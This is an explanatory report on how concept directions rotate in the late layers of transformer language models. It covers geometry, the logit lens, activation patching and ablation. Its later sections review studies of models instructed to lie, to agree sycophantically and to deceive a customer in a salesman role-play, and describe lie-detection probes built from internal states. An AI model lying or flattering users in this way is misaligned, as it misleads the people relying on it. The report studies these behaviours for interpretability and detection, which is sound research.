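# How the angles between concept representations change in the late layers of transformers

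## What is measured: layers, concept directions and angles

A transformer language model predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. It processes the text through a stack of layers, and each layer passes the next a long list of numbers for every piece. Researchers treat each list as a vector, an arrow in a space of thousands of dimensions. Many concepts, such as the truth of a statement or the formality of a sentence, correspond roughly to directions in that space. The direction for a given concept differs from layer to layer. A small number of studies, most of them from 2026, examine how these directions turn in the later layers, which parts of the model turn them, and whether representations move closer together or further apart just before the model produces its output. Nearly all of the evidence comes from open models with up to a few tens of billions of parameters, and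 much of it comes from preprints that nobody has yet replicated.

Papers on the subject use words like "rotation" and "convergence" for quite different quantities, so definitions need to be precise.

### Inside the model

A model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For example, "Colosseum" takes up four tokens in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct (*PatchLens*, 2026). An embedding table turns each token into a vector. Each token position then carries a running vector, the residual stream, to which each layer adds its output. A state is the value of the stream at one position after one layer. The model in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) has 32 layers and 4,096 dimensions, so a 20-token sentence produces 640 states of 4,096 numbers each.

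Every layer has two parts. The attention part consists of several heads, and each head computes a set of weights over the current and earlier positions and brings a weighted mix of information from them into the current one. The heads' outputs simply add up, as *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) sets out, and this is why researchers can study or replace one head at a time. The feed-forward part (also called the MLP) is a small two-layer network that works on each position alone; its individual units are the model's neurons. In the notation of Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, a layer does this:

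h(l+1) = h(l) + a(l) + m(l)

Here h(l) is the state that enters layer l, a(l) is the attention output and m(l) is the feed-forward output. Each layer adds to the stream without overwriting it, so a layer can remove information only by adding a vector that cancels it.

Before a layer's attention heads or neurons receive the state, a normalization step rescales it to a standard length. The common version, RMSNorm, divides the vector by the root mean square of its entries and then multiplies each entry by a learned weight. The input to the heads and neurons therefore depends on the state's direction and not on its original length, which is the main reason to study angles. The stream keeps its full length because the layer adds its output to the state as it was before rescaling.

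After the last layer, the model normalizes the state once more and applies the unembedding, a matrix with one vector per vocabulary token. The dot product of the final state with a token's vector is that token's score, or logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. Most studies measure at the last position of the input because each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions, so only the last has access to the whole text.

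### From texts to a direction

To find a concept direction, researchers collect texts that express the concept and matched texts that do not, run both sets through the model, and average the states of each set at one layer. The direction is the difference between the two averages, scaled to length one. Henry (2026), in *Geometric Evolution Maps*, writes it as

u(l) = (μ₊(l) − μ₋(l)) / ‖μ₊(l) − μ₋(l)‖

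where μ₊(l) is the mean state of the texts with the concept at layer l, μ₋(l) the mean state of the texts without it, and the double bars stand for length. Haim and McNamee (2026), in *Emergent Causal–Geometric Dynamics Across Depth in Large Language Models*, take differences of means in the same way, for example from the average state of "January" to the average state of "February", but they keep the original length.

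Any difference between the two averages gives a direction, even one that barely separates the texts. Henry therefore scores the separation by dividing the distance between the averages by the typical spread within each set. *The Concept Allocation Zone* (2026), Henry's companion paper, tracks this score through the layers and treats rises as the places where a concept is forming. When the score is low, the direction is unreliable, because the difference of means is mostly noise and can change at random from layer to layer.

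The measurements use directions rather than single coordinates because, in theory, the individual coordinates of the residual stream have no special meaning. Anthropic's *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* reports that real models depart from this theory and tentatively attributes this to Adam, a standard training algorithm. Cosines do not depend on the choice of axes, but a coordinate with unusually large values can still dominate them.

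The cosine of the angle θ between two vectors x and y is

cos θ = (x · y) / (‖x‖ ‖y‖)

and runs from 1 (same direction) through 0 (a right angle) to −1 (opposite directions). For two concept directions, which already have length one, the cosine is just the dot product. High-dimensional spaces are roomy, and intuition from three dimensions misleads here: two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine within about 0.016 of zero. A cosine of 0.3 between two concept directions therefore corresponds to a wide angle, about 73 degrees, and is still far more agreement than chance would produce.

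### Four different angles

The simplest meaning of "angular change" is the difference between one concept's directions at two layers, or turning across layers. Henry measures it between neighbouring layers as 1 − |u(l) · u(l−1)|, and also compares the directions at the two ends of a longer stretch of layers. Each layer's direction is estimated afresh, so turning is a difference between separate estimates rather than the tracked movement of a single object. The measure also takes the absolute value, which discards the sign, so a 180-degree reversal counts as no turn.

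Another method compares two directions within the same layer. The directions can belong to different concepts, or to one concept under two instructions. In *Representations in Motion*, Yang, Chan and colleagues (2026) take true and false statements, ask the model either to be honest or to lie, and compute the true-versus-false direction separately for each instruction. They keep the sign of the cosine between the two directions because they are looking for a reversal. Their measure, r, is the largest drop in this cosine from any layer in the first half of the model to any later layer. It ranges from 0 to 2, where 2 means that the two directions went from perfectly aligned to exactly opposite. "Rotation" in their title refers to the widening angle between the directions for the two instructions, while in Henry's paper it refers to one direction's departure from its own earlier position.

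Comparing two single states requires no averaging. *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs* (Scott, Pat and Liesaputra, 2026) compares the state at "bank" in a sentence about a river with the state at "bank" in a sentence about money, computing 1 minus their cosine at every layer. Haim and McNamee also compare single states, over a thousand Wikipedia sequences at a time, and then check whether the pairs with small angles are the ones that lead to similar predictions.

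The remaining kind of angle is between the vector that a head or neuron adds to the stream and each token's unembedding vector. The dot product of the two measures how much the component raises or lowers that token's logit. It equals the cosine of the angle multiplied by the two lengths, so it depends on the vectors' sizes as well as their directions. The textbook chapter in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls this procedure direct logit attribution. It works because the final state is a sum of everything the layers added, though the last normalization makes the result approximate unless its scaling factor is held fixed.

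Findings about one of these angles need not hold for another. If a layer applied the same rotation to every state, each concept direction would turn away from its earlier position, perhaps by a lot, but every angle within the layer would stay the same. If a layer instead took two perpendicular states of length 1 and added the same vector to both, with length 10 and perpendicular to each state, the angle between the states would fall from 90 degrees to about 8. The difference between the states would not change, and neither would any concept direction computed from such differences. So one paper can report that states crowd together in late layers, another can report that concept directions stay fixed there, and both can be right about the same model.

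### Two worked examples

Suppose a state has length 10 and a layer adds an update of length 3 at right angles to it. The state turns by arctan(3/10), or 16.7 degrees. If the state has length 100, the same update turns it by only 1.7 degrees.

Real models reach the second situation as depth increases. At the start of training, every attention or feed-forward output has the same expected length because normalization fixes the scale of its input, while the stream they add to grows from layer to layer. In Llama 3.1 70B, on ten problems from a set of school mathematics questions, Csordás and colleagues found that the stream grows quickly and the layers' outputs grow more slowly. The ratio of output to stream holds steady through the first half of the model, drops sharply near the middle and rises again only in the last few layers. *LayerRoPE* (2026) describes the same growth in smaller models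 under the two usual placements of normalization. This pattern does not seem to be inevitable, since *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) presents a redesigned stream that each layer turns by about the same amount on average.

This matters for any claim that directions become stable late in a model, because some slowing follows from arithmetic alone. The example concerns a single state, but the same arithmetic applies to a concept direction, with the difference between the two averages in place of the state and the layer's addition to that difference in place of the update. When the difference is already long, a layer has to add a large perpendicular component to turn it much.

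The sizes of the turns between layers do not determine the total turn. Suppose a direction passes through five layers and turns by about 26 degrees, a cosine of 0.9, at each one. If all five turns go the same way in one plane, the angles add to 129 degrees and the total cosine is about −0.63. If each turn goes into a dimension that the path has not used before, the cosines multiply to 0.9 to the fifth power, or 0.59, which is an angle of about 54 degrees. A path that doubles back can even finish where it started. A paper that reports only the step sizes or only the total turn therefore leaves the other unknown.

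A measure that discards the sign converts −0.63 to 0.63, which barely differs from 0.59, even though the first direction has turned well past a right angle and the second has not.

### Tools for looking and for intervening

*PatchLens* sorts the standard techniques into those that observe the model's internal state and those that alter it. The logit lens is an observing technique. It applies the final normalization and the unembedding to a state from an intermediate layer, as though the model ended there, and shows which tokens score highest. It takes almost no computation and often gives sensible results, but it assumes that a middle layer uses the same directions for tokens as the last layer does. If the directions turn between those layers, the lens will miss information. *MicroLens* (2026) lists corrected versions that researchers have built for this reason. The tuned lens learns a separate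 translation for each layer, and the newer Jacobian lens estimates how a small change at a given layer affects the final layer on average.

In activation patching, the experimenter runs the model on two inputs, copies an internal activation from one run into the other, and records how the output changes. The activation can be the whole state at one position or the output of one attention head. Yang and colleagues, for instance, take a head's average output under the instruction to lie and insert it into a run under the instruction to be honest. If the answer shifts towards the lie, that head's output affects lying, at least in this setting. Patching a whole state is a less specific test because it copies everything the state contains, not only the concept under study.

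Ablation removes something instead. Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, delete entire layers, while Henry removes a single direction. The usual way to remove a direction u is to subtract each state h's component along it, leaving h − (h · u)u. This experiment needs a comparison with random directions, because damage alone is weak evidence that the chosen direction matters. Later layers also sometimes compensate for a missing part, so a small effect does not prove that the part was unused.

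To compare predictions, most of these studies use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between two probability distributions P and Q over next tokens:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(i) log (P(i)/Q(i))

The KL divergence is zero when P and Q are identical and grows without limit when P assigns substantial probability to tokens to which Q assigns almost none. It also depends on the order of the two distributions. With two possible tokens, P at 90 and 10 per cent and Q at 50 and 50, KL(P‖Q) is 0.37 and KL(Q‖P) is 0.51 (in natural logarithms). For this reason, Haim and McNamee use a symmetric version. Cosine distance cannot exceed 2, so overlaying the two curves on one chart requires care.

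### Where the late layers begin

Lad and colleagues give the most widely applicable outline of what happens at each depth. When they deleted layers or swapped neighbouring ones in open GPT-2 and Pythia models, the models kept 72 to 95 per cent of their original top predictions. Changes to the first and last layers did the most damage. Based on these results and measurements on three more model families, they hypothesise that inference has four stages.

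In the earliest layers, "detokenization", attention goes mostly to nearby tokens and the model joins fragments into words and names. In the next stage, "feature engineering", a simple classifier trained on the states gets better at telling whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, and does best around the middle of the model. The logit lens still gives very uncertain predictions at these depths, because the model has represented the meaning but not yet turned it into a next token. "Prediction ensembling" starts at about the midpoint, where many neurons jointly raise the scores of plausible tokens. Lad and colleagues identify these prediction neurons, which strongly promote a few tokens and barely affect the rest, by comparing each neuron's output vector with the unembedding. Their share peaks at roughly 85 per cent of the model's depth. In the final layers, "residual sharpening",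 neurons that lower the scores of particular tokens outnumber prediction neurons, and the next-token distribution narrows further.

These boundaries are approximate, as the paper notes, and several stages can overlap within one layer. Other studies divide the layers differently. Csordás and colleagues place their change of regime near the middle of the model, Yang and colleagues count the whole first half as early, and Haim and McNamee start the late phase at roughly the last third, where interventions on the predicted answer begin to work better than interventions on the input. In a model of 32 layers, "late" could begin at layer 17 or at layer 22, and the peak of the prediction neurons would fall around layer 27. A result that holds for the last third may well not hold for the last two layers. Below, "late layers" means roughly the last third, except where a study defines the term differently.

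There are four accounts of late-layer geometry. For Henry, a concept's direction turns while the concept forms and then settles, changing little from one layer to the next. Yang and colleagues see turning as the way a model adapts a fact it already holds to the task in the prompt. Scott and colleagues describe a reconvergence, in which the states for two senses of a word are furthest apart in the middle layers and then move closer again while the predictions separate. In Haim and McNamee's account, the late angles between states come to reflect how similar the coming predictions are. The accounts disagree, or at least have not been reconciled, on three questions. The first is whether a concept really turns or the whole space turns with it, which is harder to settle because of anisotropy (the tendency of all states to share a common direction). The second is whether a few attention heads are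 mainly responsible for bringing concepts together, and the third is under what conditions late representations move closer instead of apart.

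## First account: concept directions turn while they form, then settle

Henry, an independent researcher, argues that a concept becomes separable over a stretch of layers, and that its direction turns a long way during that stretch before holding roughly still. On this account, a direction computed too early can be nearly perpendicular to the same concept's later direction. Henry therefore considers it a mistake to compute the direction once, at a single layer, and rely on it from then on, as many methods for monitoring or steering language models do.

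The account has two versions, from May and August 2026, which differ greatly. Henry's May post for general readers, *Enter The Concept Allocation Zone (CAZ)*, recommended taking the direction just past the stretch because the model has by then "committed to a direction". The August revision still says that concept directions turn, but it withdraws most of what version 1 claimed about the place where the turning stops. The figures below come from the August version unless the text mentions version 1.

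### From texts to an entry-exit cosine

Henry used 250 pairs of passages for each of 17 concepts, which range from negation and formality to deception and urgency. (Exfiltration, the unauthorised transfer of data, has 249.) Fourteen language models from five companies wrote the passages, most of them 150 to 350 tokens long, and pairs were kept only if every model that contributed to them agreed on the label. Henry ran the passages through 29 base models (models not trained to follow instructions) with 70 million to 14 billion parameters, which gave 493 cases of one concept in one model. In each case, Henry took the state at the last token after each layer and computed that layer's concept direction, u(l).

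Thirty-one human raters later checked 180 of the pairs, and 14 of the 17 concepts held up reasonably well. The passages meant to lack moral valence were morally bad instead of neutral, so that direction runs from bad to good rather than from absent to present. Causation and deception have a milder form of the same problem. The geometry is still a fair measurement of whatever contrast the texts contain, but a statement such as "deception settles late" needs more care because that contrast may not be simply the presence or absence of deception.

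The separation score, which the previous section described in words, is

S(l) = ‖μ₊(l) − μ₋(l)‖ / √(½ (tr Σ₊(l) + tr Σ₋(l)))

where Σ₊ and Σ₋ are the covariance matrices of the states with and without the concept, and tr, the trace, adds up the variances over all dimensions. A score of 1 means that the two averages lie as far apart as a typical state lies from its own average.

The score often peaks at more than one depth. In *The Concept Allocation Zone*, Henry cuts the curve at the low point between each pair of neighbouring peaks and calls each piece a Concept Allocation Zone, which this report shortens to "segment". For causation in OPT-2.7B, a 32-layer model from Meta, the peaks lie at layers 1, 4 and 23, which gives three segments. The 493 cases average 2.21 segments. Segments cover the whole model, so the first always starts at the first layer and the last always ends at the last layer,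 whatever the shape of the curve there. Causation in GPT-2 XL has a single segment that spans all 48 layers. The number of segments also depends on software defaults, such as the minimum size of a peak and the minimum depth of a valley between segments, and Henry has not tested how the results change with them.

The turn between neighbouring layers, 1 − |u(l) · u(l−1)|, is what Henry calls the angular velocity, ω(l). The entry-exit cosine

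EEC = cos(u(start), u(end))

compares the directions at the two ends of a segment. The handoff layer

L_H = min(end + 1, N − 1)

is the first layer past the segment, in a model whose N layers carry the numbers 0 to N − 1. Henry calls the direction at the segment's last layer the settled direction.

The handoff layer is defined only by a low point in S(l). The definition doesn't use ω, so the layer does not mark a place where anyone observed the turning stop, though its name may suggest that. Version 1 did describe a rule with a threshold of 0.05 on angular velocity, but Henry now states that the software never contained one. In the available check, Henry's own validation study, low points in S(l) coincided with changes in the turning no more often than in shuffled data, according to *The Concept Allocation Zone*.

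### How far the directions turn

The mean entry-exit cosine over the 493 cases is 0.285, an angle of about 73 degrees. (Version 1 gave 0.233; the new figure averages the segments consistently.) The cosine is below 0.5 in 91.5 per cent of cases and below 0.1 in 15.4 per cent. Every model shows the effect, with mean cosines ranging from 0.103 for GPT-2 to 0.489 for Qwen2.5-3B. The largest turn between two neighbouring layers averages 0.380, which corresponds to a cosine of 0.62, or roughly 52 degrees.

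Estimation error could also make a concept's direction appear to turn. To test this, Henry split each concept's text pairs in half and compared the directions computed from the two halves at the same layer. Across seven models from six families, the two directions had a mean cosine of 0.970, or an angle of about 14 degrees. A concept whose direction did not turn should therefore have an entry-exit cosine near 0.970, not near 0.285.

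Henry acknowledges a weakness in this comparison. The split-half agreement of 0.970 comes from the layer where separation peaks and the direction is easiest to estimate, while the entry-exit cosine starts from a segment's first layer, where the signal is weaker. If the errors at the two ends are independent, a direction that never turns has an expected cosine of about √(a × b), where a and b are the split-half agreements at the two layers. With b at 0.970, a would have to be about 0.08 for noise alone to produce a cosine of 0.285. An estimate that poor contains almost no signal, which seems unlikely for a segment that starts at a low point halfway through a model. It is more plausible for the 493 of 1,091 segments that start at the model's first layer, where separation is often close to zero. Henry is probably right that the difference is too large for noise to explain entirely, but 73 degrees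 may well be an overestimate. Repeating the split-half test at the entry layers would show by how much, and Henry says this would need no new model runs.

Only Gemma-2-2B fails even the easier test. The two halves agree at only 0.760, apparently because this model spreads each concept over many more dimensions than the others do. Henry estimates that it would need roughly 15 times as many text pairs to be as stable as GPT-2. Version 1 presented the odd Gemma results as evidence about that family's architecture. Version 2 withdraws that interpretation but keeps the numbers in the averages, with a warning.

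The entry-exit cosine also depends on how finely the detector divides the curve. Directions have fewer layers in which to turn in a narrow segment, and the correlation between a segment's width and its cosine is −0.53. Different detector settings would therefore change the mean even if the models stayed the same. The averaging method matters too, since counting every segment equally, instead of every case, raises the mean to 0.342. The largest single-layer turn barely depends on width (correlation −0.07), so 0.380 is the more robust figure, although it can also be noisy if the turn falls in the earliest layers.

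Because ω discards the sign, a turn of 128 degrees gets the same score as one of 52. *The Concept Allocation Zone* also defines a signed version, u(l) · u(l−1), which drops sharply when the direction reverses, but the corpus-wide results use the unsigned one. Henry defends this choice by arguing that opposite directions lie on the same line. That argument is reasonable if the goal is to delete the line from the model's state, but poor if the goal is to read off whether a statement is true.

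It is also unclear what "turning" means here, because layers only add to the residual stream. Suppose the difference between the two averages starts with length 1, and later layers add a perpendicular difference of length 3.4. The cosine between the old and new directions is then 0.28, almost exactly Henry's average, even though the original component has not changed. For instance, early layers might separate credible text from dubious text by vocabulary, and later layers by meaning.

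Some of the data are consistent with this account. In 34 cases with two peaks, *The Concept Allocation Zone* reports mean cosines of 0.12 to 0.41, depending on the concept, between the directions at the shallow and deep peaks. Version 1 of the paper interpreted this as an abrupt switch between two encodings. Version 2 concludes that the data cannot distinguish two encodings from one direction that rotates gradually. Henry's test of the vocabulary idea in particular found little support for it, since directions at both peaks had a cosine of only about 0.02 with the embeddings of relevant words. These measurements also do not show whether the concept turns by itself or along with the whole space, or whether attention heads or feed-forward layers cause the change.

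### Where they settle, and whether they stay settled

To measure how deep in a model a concept settles, Henry took the highest-scoring segment in each case. The score combines the height of the peak, the width of the segment and how concentrated the states are along one direction. The relative depth is that segment's handoff layer divided by the number of layers. In the 23 models for which Henry reports this depth, most concepts settle in the last 15 to 30 per cent of the layers. Specificity settles earliest, at a mean depth of 0.629, and threat severity settles latest, at 0.911.

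Part of this is built into the method. Every case has a final segment that ends at the last layer by definition, and these make up 45.2 per cent of all segments. For causation, certainty and authorization, the median settling depth is 0.964, or 27/28, the position of the last layer in a 28-layer model. In such a case, "settles late" means only that the separation curve had no further low point before the last layer. The concepts with earlier medians (0.607 for specificity; 0.750 for plurality, formality and credibility) are more informative, because the detector found a boundary inside the model.

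Henry also reports that concepts with lower entry-exit cosines settle deeper. The rank correlation across the 17 concepts is −0.75, though Henry had called the two quantities independent in version 1. But wide segments turn more and end later. With width held constant, the correlation weakens to −0.54 in the 23 models and −0.44 in all 29, where it is no longer significant.

Version 2 withdraws version 1's claim that a settled direction remains stable through the rest of the model. Version 1 reported a mean cosine of 0.942 and a median of 1.000, but the cosines of 1.000 came from handoffs at the last layer, where the calculation compares the last layer with itself. Excluding such cases leaves 598 segments, for which Henry measures the single step from the segment's last layer to the handoff layer. The mean cosine is 0.828, and only 51.7 per cent of the segments exceed 0.85. The step is smaller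 than the largest turns during formation (0.172 against 0.380 in units of ω), so there is some slowing. But a cosine of 0.828 corresponds to a turn of 34 degrees in one layer, which few people would call settled. Henry did not measure what happens between the handoff layer and the output.

The step gets smaller with depth. Its mean cosine is 0.814 after a model's shallowest segment and 0.844, 0.863 and 0.905 after the next three, although the last figure is based on only 12 segments. This is the paper's best evidence that concept directions settle with depth. But the same pattern could arise by arithmetic alone if the difference between the averages grows longer, and Henry has no control that would distinguish the two explanations.

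### What happens when the direction is removed

Geometry alone cannot show whether a direction affects the model's computation, so Henry removed the settled direction from every state at the handoff layer, ran the later layers, and measured how much separation remained at the last layer. Over 472 cases, this reduced the separation by 66.3 per cent on average. Removing random directions reduced it by 0.07 per cent, and in every case removing the concept direction reduced it more than removing any of the ten random directions Henry tried.

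That rules out general damage as the explanation, but it doesn't support the large ratio in version 1's summary, where the concept direction was 377 times as effective as a random one. In a space of d dimensions, a random direction has an expected squared overlap of 1/d with any fixed direction, so the ratio is larger in a wider model for purely arithmetical reasons. The ratio is now 2,552, and Henry advises against drawing any conclusions from it.

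The 66.3 per cent figure also has limits. Removing u(l) at layer l sets the difference between the two averages to zero at that layer by definition, so the only evidence is how much of the difference the later layers restore. Few later layers remain when the handoff layer is close to the end. The 472 cases exclude 21 in which removal did not reduce separation. Most of these come from GPT-2 and GPT-2 Medium, where removal often increased separation for reasons that Henry cannot explain.

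How well a layer separates concepts is also a different question from how much those concepts affect the model's behaviour. *The Concept Allocation Zone* mentions a small pilot on next-token predictions, in which removing concept directions had an effect specific to those directions in 27 of 28 models. But removing them at the layer of peak separation worked no better than removing them at matched control layers.

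Henry also used removal to test whether the handoff layer is a good place to take the direction from, comparing the handoff layers with the layers of peak separation and using one layer per segment for each. The handoff layers did better in 341 of 493 cases (69.2 per cent), and in most concepts for 21 of the 29 models. But depth alone could produce this advantage, because a handoff layer is usually deeper than the corresponding peak and never shallower, and a later removal leaves the model fewer layers in which to rebuild what it lost.

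Version 1 claimed to have ruled out depth alone as the explanation. Its control layers were at a similar depth to the handoff layers but chosen without regard to settling, and the handoff layers outperformed them in 88 per cent of cases. But the test removed directions at every handoff layer in a case and at only one control layer, matched in depth to the shallowest handoff. When Henry gave each handoff layer its own control at a similar depth, the handoff layers outperformed the controls in 263 of 493 cases, or 53.3 per cent, which is indistinguishable from chance (p = 0.456). Leaving out the problematic models gives the handoff layers a small advantage, but only one of the eight combinations of models and statistics that Henry tried reached significance. Version 2 withdraws the claim that settling adds anything beyond depth.

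The corrected control is less damaging to the account than it might appear. A final segment has no layers after it, so its control has to come from inside the segment, as close in depth to the handoff layer as possible. At least one control layer came from inside a segment in 453 of the 493 cases. If a direction has already steadied by the second-to-last layer, comparing that layer with the last one will show no difference, whether or not settling matters. Another of Henry's checks also suggests that the exact layer doesn't matter much, provided it is late enough. Choosing the handoff layer from one half of the texts and testing it on the other half hardly changed the advantage over the peak (112 of 134 cases, against 113), even though the two halves picked the same layer only 55.2 per cent of the time.

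A looser test compared the handoff layers with windows of the same width placed at random depths in 13 models. The handoff layers did better in 169 of 221 cases overall, but in fewer than half of the cases for GPT-2 and two Qwen models. This test does not control for depth, so it is not enough to support the claim that concept directions settle.

Version 2 also drops a finding about attention design. Some models give every attention head its own keys and values, the vectors that determine what a head attends to and what it copies, while others share them among groups of heads. In version 1, almost only the models with unshared keys and values showed the handoff advantage. With more models and new measurements, 13 of 17 unshared models and 6 of 9 shared models show it, which is no real difference.

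The most suggestive result for practical purposes comes from a pilot that Henry does not count as a finding. The pilot tested one concept (sentiment) in one model (Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct). Adding one fixed direction in the deep segments barely changed the model's output, while adding each layer's own direction had the strongest effect of any method in the pilot. If this holds up, steering late in a model requires a direction that turns with the concept, and the turning continues deeper than "settled" suggests. Nobody has yet checked whether the model's text stayed coherent at the strongest setting.

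### Does separation fade in the last layers?

In *The Concept Allocation Zone*, Henry also argues that as the last layers prepare the next-token prediction, structure tied to particular words replaces some of the concept structure in the states. According to Henry, this is the only phase in which separation actually decays. Earlier dips between peaks may instead occur because the model has reassigned a direction to a different concept.

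The main support for this account is a measurement of how far S(l) falls between its final peak and the last layer, in 28 models and 17 concepts. On average, the last layer keeps roughly 85 per cent of the separation at the peak (a mean ratio of 0.848). The fall tends to be larger when more layers remain after the peak (a correlation of −0.265 with the ratio). A smaller set of 182 measurements shows a weak correlation (0.173) with how closely the concept's words cluster in the unembedding. The measurements share models and concepts, so the effective sample is smaller than these counts, and Henry labels the analysis exploratory. The original prediction, which linked late decay to the unembedding, assumed a single peak followed by a single decline. It could not be tested because most curves had several peaks.

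This is weak support for "only". A curve that has passed its last peak goes down almost by definition, so a ratio somewhat below 1 is unsurprising. Henry interprets a dip in the middle layers as reassignment and a dip at the end as decay, but the score S(l) is the same in both places, and Henry lists the cause of the middle dips as unresolved. Some concepts have few layers left in which to decay, because they peak so late. Credibility in GPT-2 XL, for example, reaches its highest separation at layer 45 of 48. Because S(l) is a ratio, it can also fall when the states within each set spread out, even if the two averages stay equally far apart. A few dimensions with very large values can dominate that spread, as Henry notes, so a lower score in the last layers doesn't necessarily mean the concept has become harder to read.

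## Second account: turning is how a model adapts a known fact to its task

In Henry's experiments, the model only reads passages that either contain a concept or lack it. Yang and colleagues instead ask the model whether a statement is true and instruct it either to answer honestly or to lie. On their account, the model first represents what is true in much the same way under both instructions, then turns the true-versus-false direction to produce the answer it was instructed to give. Turning would then adapt a fact the model already has, whereas Henry treats it as part of how a concept forms.

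### Two directions at every layer

The tasks use simple claims, such as "Antananarivo is a name of a country", and quiz questions. There is one honest prompt and 156 prompts that ask for lies, including "Lie on the following question" and "Give answers that oppose what is true". Most of the results come from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a 32-layer model trained to follow instructions. The team repeated the tasks in Olmo-3-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-4B-Instruct, and found a noisier pattern in the Olmo model, which lies less reliably when told to. The main analysis excludes trials in which a model disobeyed, and this affects what the results can show.

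If c(i) is the signed cosine at layer i between the true-versus-false directions from the honest and the lying runs, the rotation metric r, which runs from 0 to 2, is

r = max [c(i) − c(j)], with layer i in the first half and layer j in the second

Because a cosine cannot exceed 1, any r above 1 means that the cosine became negative somewhere in the second half. The average r for lying is 1.447, and a prompt with that value must reach a cosine of −0.447 or lower, an angle of at least 117 degrees.

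Unlike Henry's comparison between layers, r does not detect a turn that the two directions make together. They could stay opposite through the last third of a model while both kept turning, so r cannot show whether either direction stops turning. It also cannot show which of the two moved. Yang and colleagues describe the lying direction as rotating away from the honest one, but the cosine shows only that the angle between them widens, and the honest direction may well be turning too.

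### An early start and a late finish

In the first few layers, the honest and lying states largely overlap. They then split into true and false clusters, and the two directions are roughly parallel. The cosine between the directions starts to fall at about layer 9. They reach a right angle in the middle layers and are nearly opposite by the later ones.

Layer 9 is less than a third of the way through the model, so the turning begins well before the late layers, although it ends in them. An older study also found an early change. In *Localizing Lying in Llama*, Campbell, Ren and Guo (2023) trained linear classifiers, or probes, on the outputs of individual attention heads in Llama-2-70b-chat, which has 80 layers. In many heads, the honest and lying probes pointed in the same direction before about layer 23 and in opposite directions after it. Campbell and colleagues suggested that the model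 estimates the truth and then negates it, which is essentially the account that Yang and colleagues develop.

Long, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, studied the same Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks each state into many features, only a few of which are active at once. The average features under honest and lying instructions diverged most sharply between layers 10 and 16, while those under honest and neutral instructions kept a cosine above 0.95 throughout. They also conclude that the factual signal survives the instruction to lie, because probes could predict the model's answer under every instruction. That inference is weak because they trained a separate probe for each instruction, and a probe trained only on lies can predict the answer equally well whether the state encodes the truth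 or its opposite.

### Flattery, seating plans and hallucination

If turning is a general way of adapting a known fact, it should also occur in tasks unrelated to lying. In the sycophancy task, the user states a wrong opinion and the system prompt tells the model to agree. In the spatial task, Alice and Bob face each other across a table with a plant on Alice's left, and the model has to say which side the plant is on for Alice or for Bob. The relevant direction in this task runs from left to right.

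Yang and colleagues use hallucination as the control. They compare questions that the model gets right in at least eight of ten attempts with questions that it gets wrong in at least eight of ten. They reason that a model that doesn't know a fact has no representation of it to turn.

To test whether a value of r could arise by chance, they shuffled the truth labels 10,000 times and recomputed it.

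| Task | Prompts | Mean r | Standard deviation | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lying | 148 | 1.447 | 0.235 | below 0.0001 |
| Spatial perspective | 20 | 1.402 | 0.026 | below 0.0001 |
| Sycophancy | 97 | 1.162 | 0.122 | 0.632 |
| Hallucination | 20 | 0.881 | 0.089 | 0.0003 |

The spatial result is the best evidence that the effect extends beyond truth and falsehood. The sycophancy result is much less convincing than the paper's text suggests, because shuffled labels gave an r at least as large about 63 per cent of the time. Hallucination passes the same shuffling test, although it was meant to be a negative control and so should have shown no effect.

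The test may be unusually strict for sycophancy. A random split of the statements usually puts a few more true ones on one side. If both conditions share the split, that imbalance will reverse along with the answers, so shuffled data could also show a rotation. In any case, no fixed value of r means "no rotation", and an r of about 1 means little without its own baseline. This also limits how much can be learned from comparing prompts where the model lied as told, with an average r of 1.448, to those where it answered truthfully instead, with an average of 1.030. The difference is in the expected direction, but the truthful answers come from only six prompts.

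### Following a single answer

Because a concept direction is an average over many trials, Yang and colleagues also track individual trials. They project the state at every layer onto three axes, which run from false to true statements, from honest to lying instructions, and from failed to successful lies. The projections trace each trial's path through the model.

The paths start close together and separate at around layer 9, where the averaged directions also begin to diverge. When the model fails to lie, its path follows that of successful lies on the instruction axis but that of honest answers on the success axis. The states therefore carry separate information about the instruction and whether the model followed it.

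A simple classifier given these projections could distinguish honest answers, successful lies and failed lies with 90 per cent accuracy, compared with 33 per cent for guessing. Accuracy fell to 77 per cent on prompts held out from training. Some of that accuracy could still come from wording, since new prompts about lying resemble the old ones. The classifier also receives projections from across the layers, including those where the answer is nearly complete, so the 90 per cent figure does not measure how early anyone could detect a lie.

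A further experiment removes the explicit instruction. In one scenario, the model plays a Volkswagen salesman whose job is to make the sale, and a customer asks whether the company's rigged emissions test was an accident. The true-versus-false directions diverge across layers here too. A classifier trained on explicit lies reached 68 per cent accuracy on the implicit scenarios, and one trained on implicit lies reached 76 per cent on the explicit ones. When tested on the same kind of lies they were trained on, the classifiers reached 90 and 82 per cent respectively. This partial overlap makes it hard to attribute the whole effect to words like "lie" in the prompt.

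### Is it the fact that turns, or just the answer?

A simpler explanation is that the late direction mostly encodes the coming answer. By the last layer, the state at the position where the model answers has to favour either "True" or "False". True statements lead to "True" under the honest instruction and to "False" under the lying instruction, without exception once trials where the model didn't follow the instruction are removed. If this explanation is right, the directions for the two conditions must end up opposed because their answers are. The same holds for the spatial task, since Alice's left is Bob's right.

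This explanation does not even require the representation of the fact to change. Suppose the difference between true and false statements has a part t that encodes the truth, and that later layers add a perpendicular part a that encodes the answer. The difference is t + a in the honest runs and t − a in the lying runs, and the cosine between them is

c = (‖t‖² − ‖a‖²) / (‖t‖² + ‖a‖²)

The cosine is 1 with no answer part, 0 when the two parts are equally long, and −0.8 when the answer part is three times as long as the truth part. Lengthening the answer part therefore reproduces the sequence from parallel through perpendicular to nearly opposite without changing t. The cosine reaches −0.447 when the answer part is only about 1.6 times as long as the truth part.

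The simpler explanation cannot account for the layers where the directions are parallel. The directions agree there even though the answers will be opposite, so they cannot be encoding the answer. This is good evidence for the first half of the account, that the model represents the truth in a similar way under both instructions. The evidence for the second half, that the model transforms that representation, is much weaker.

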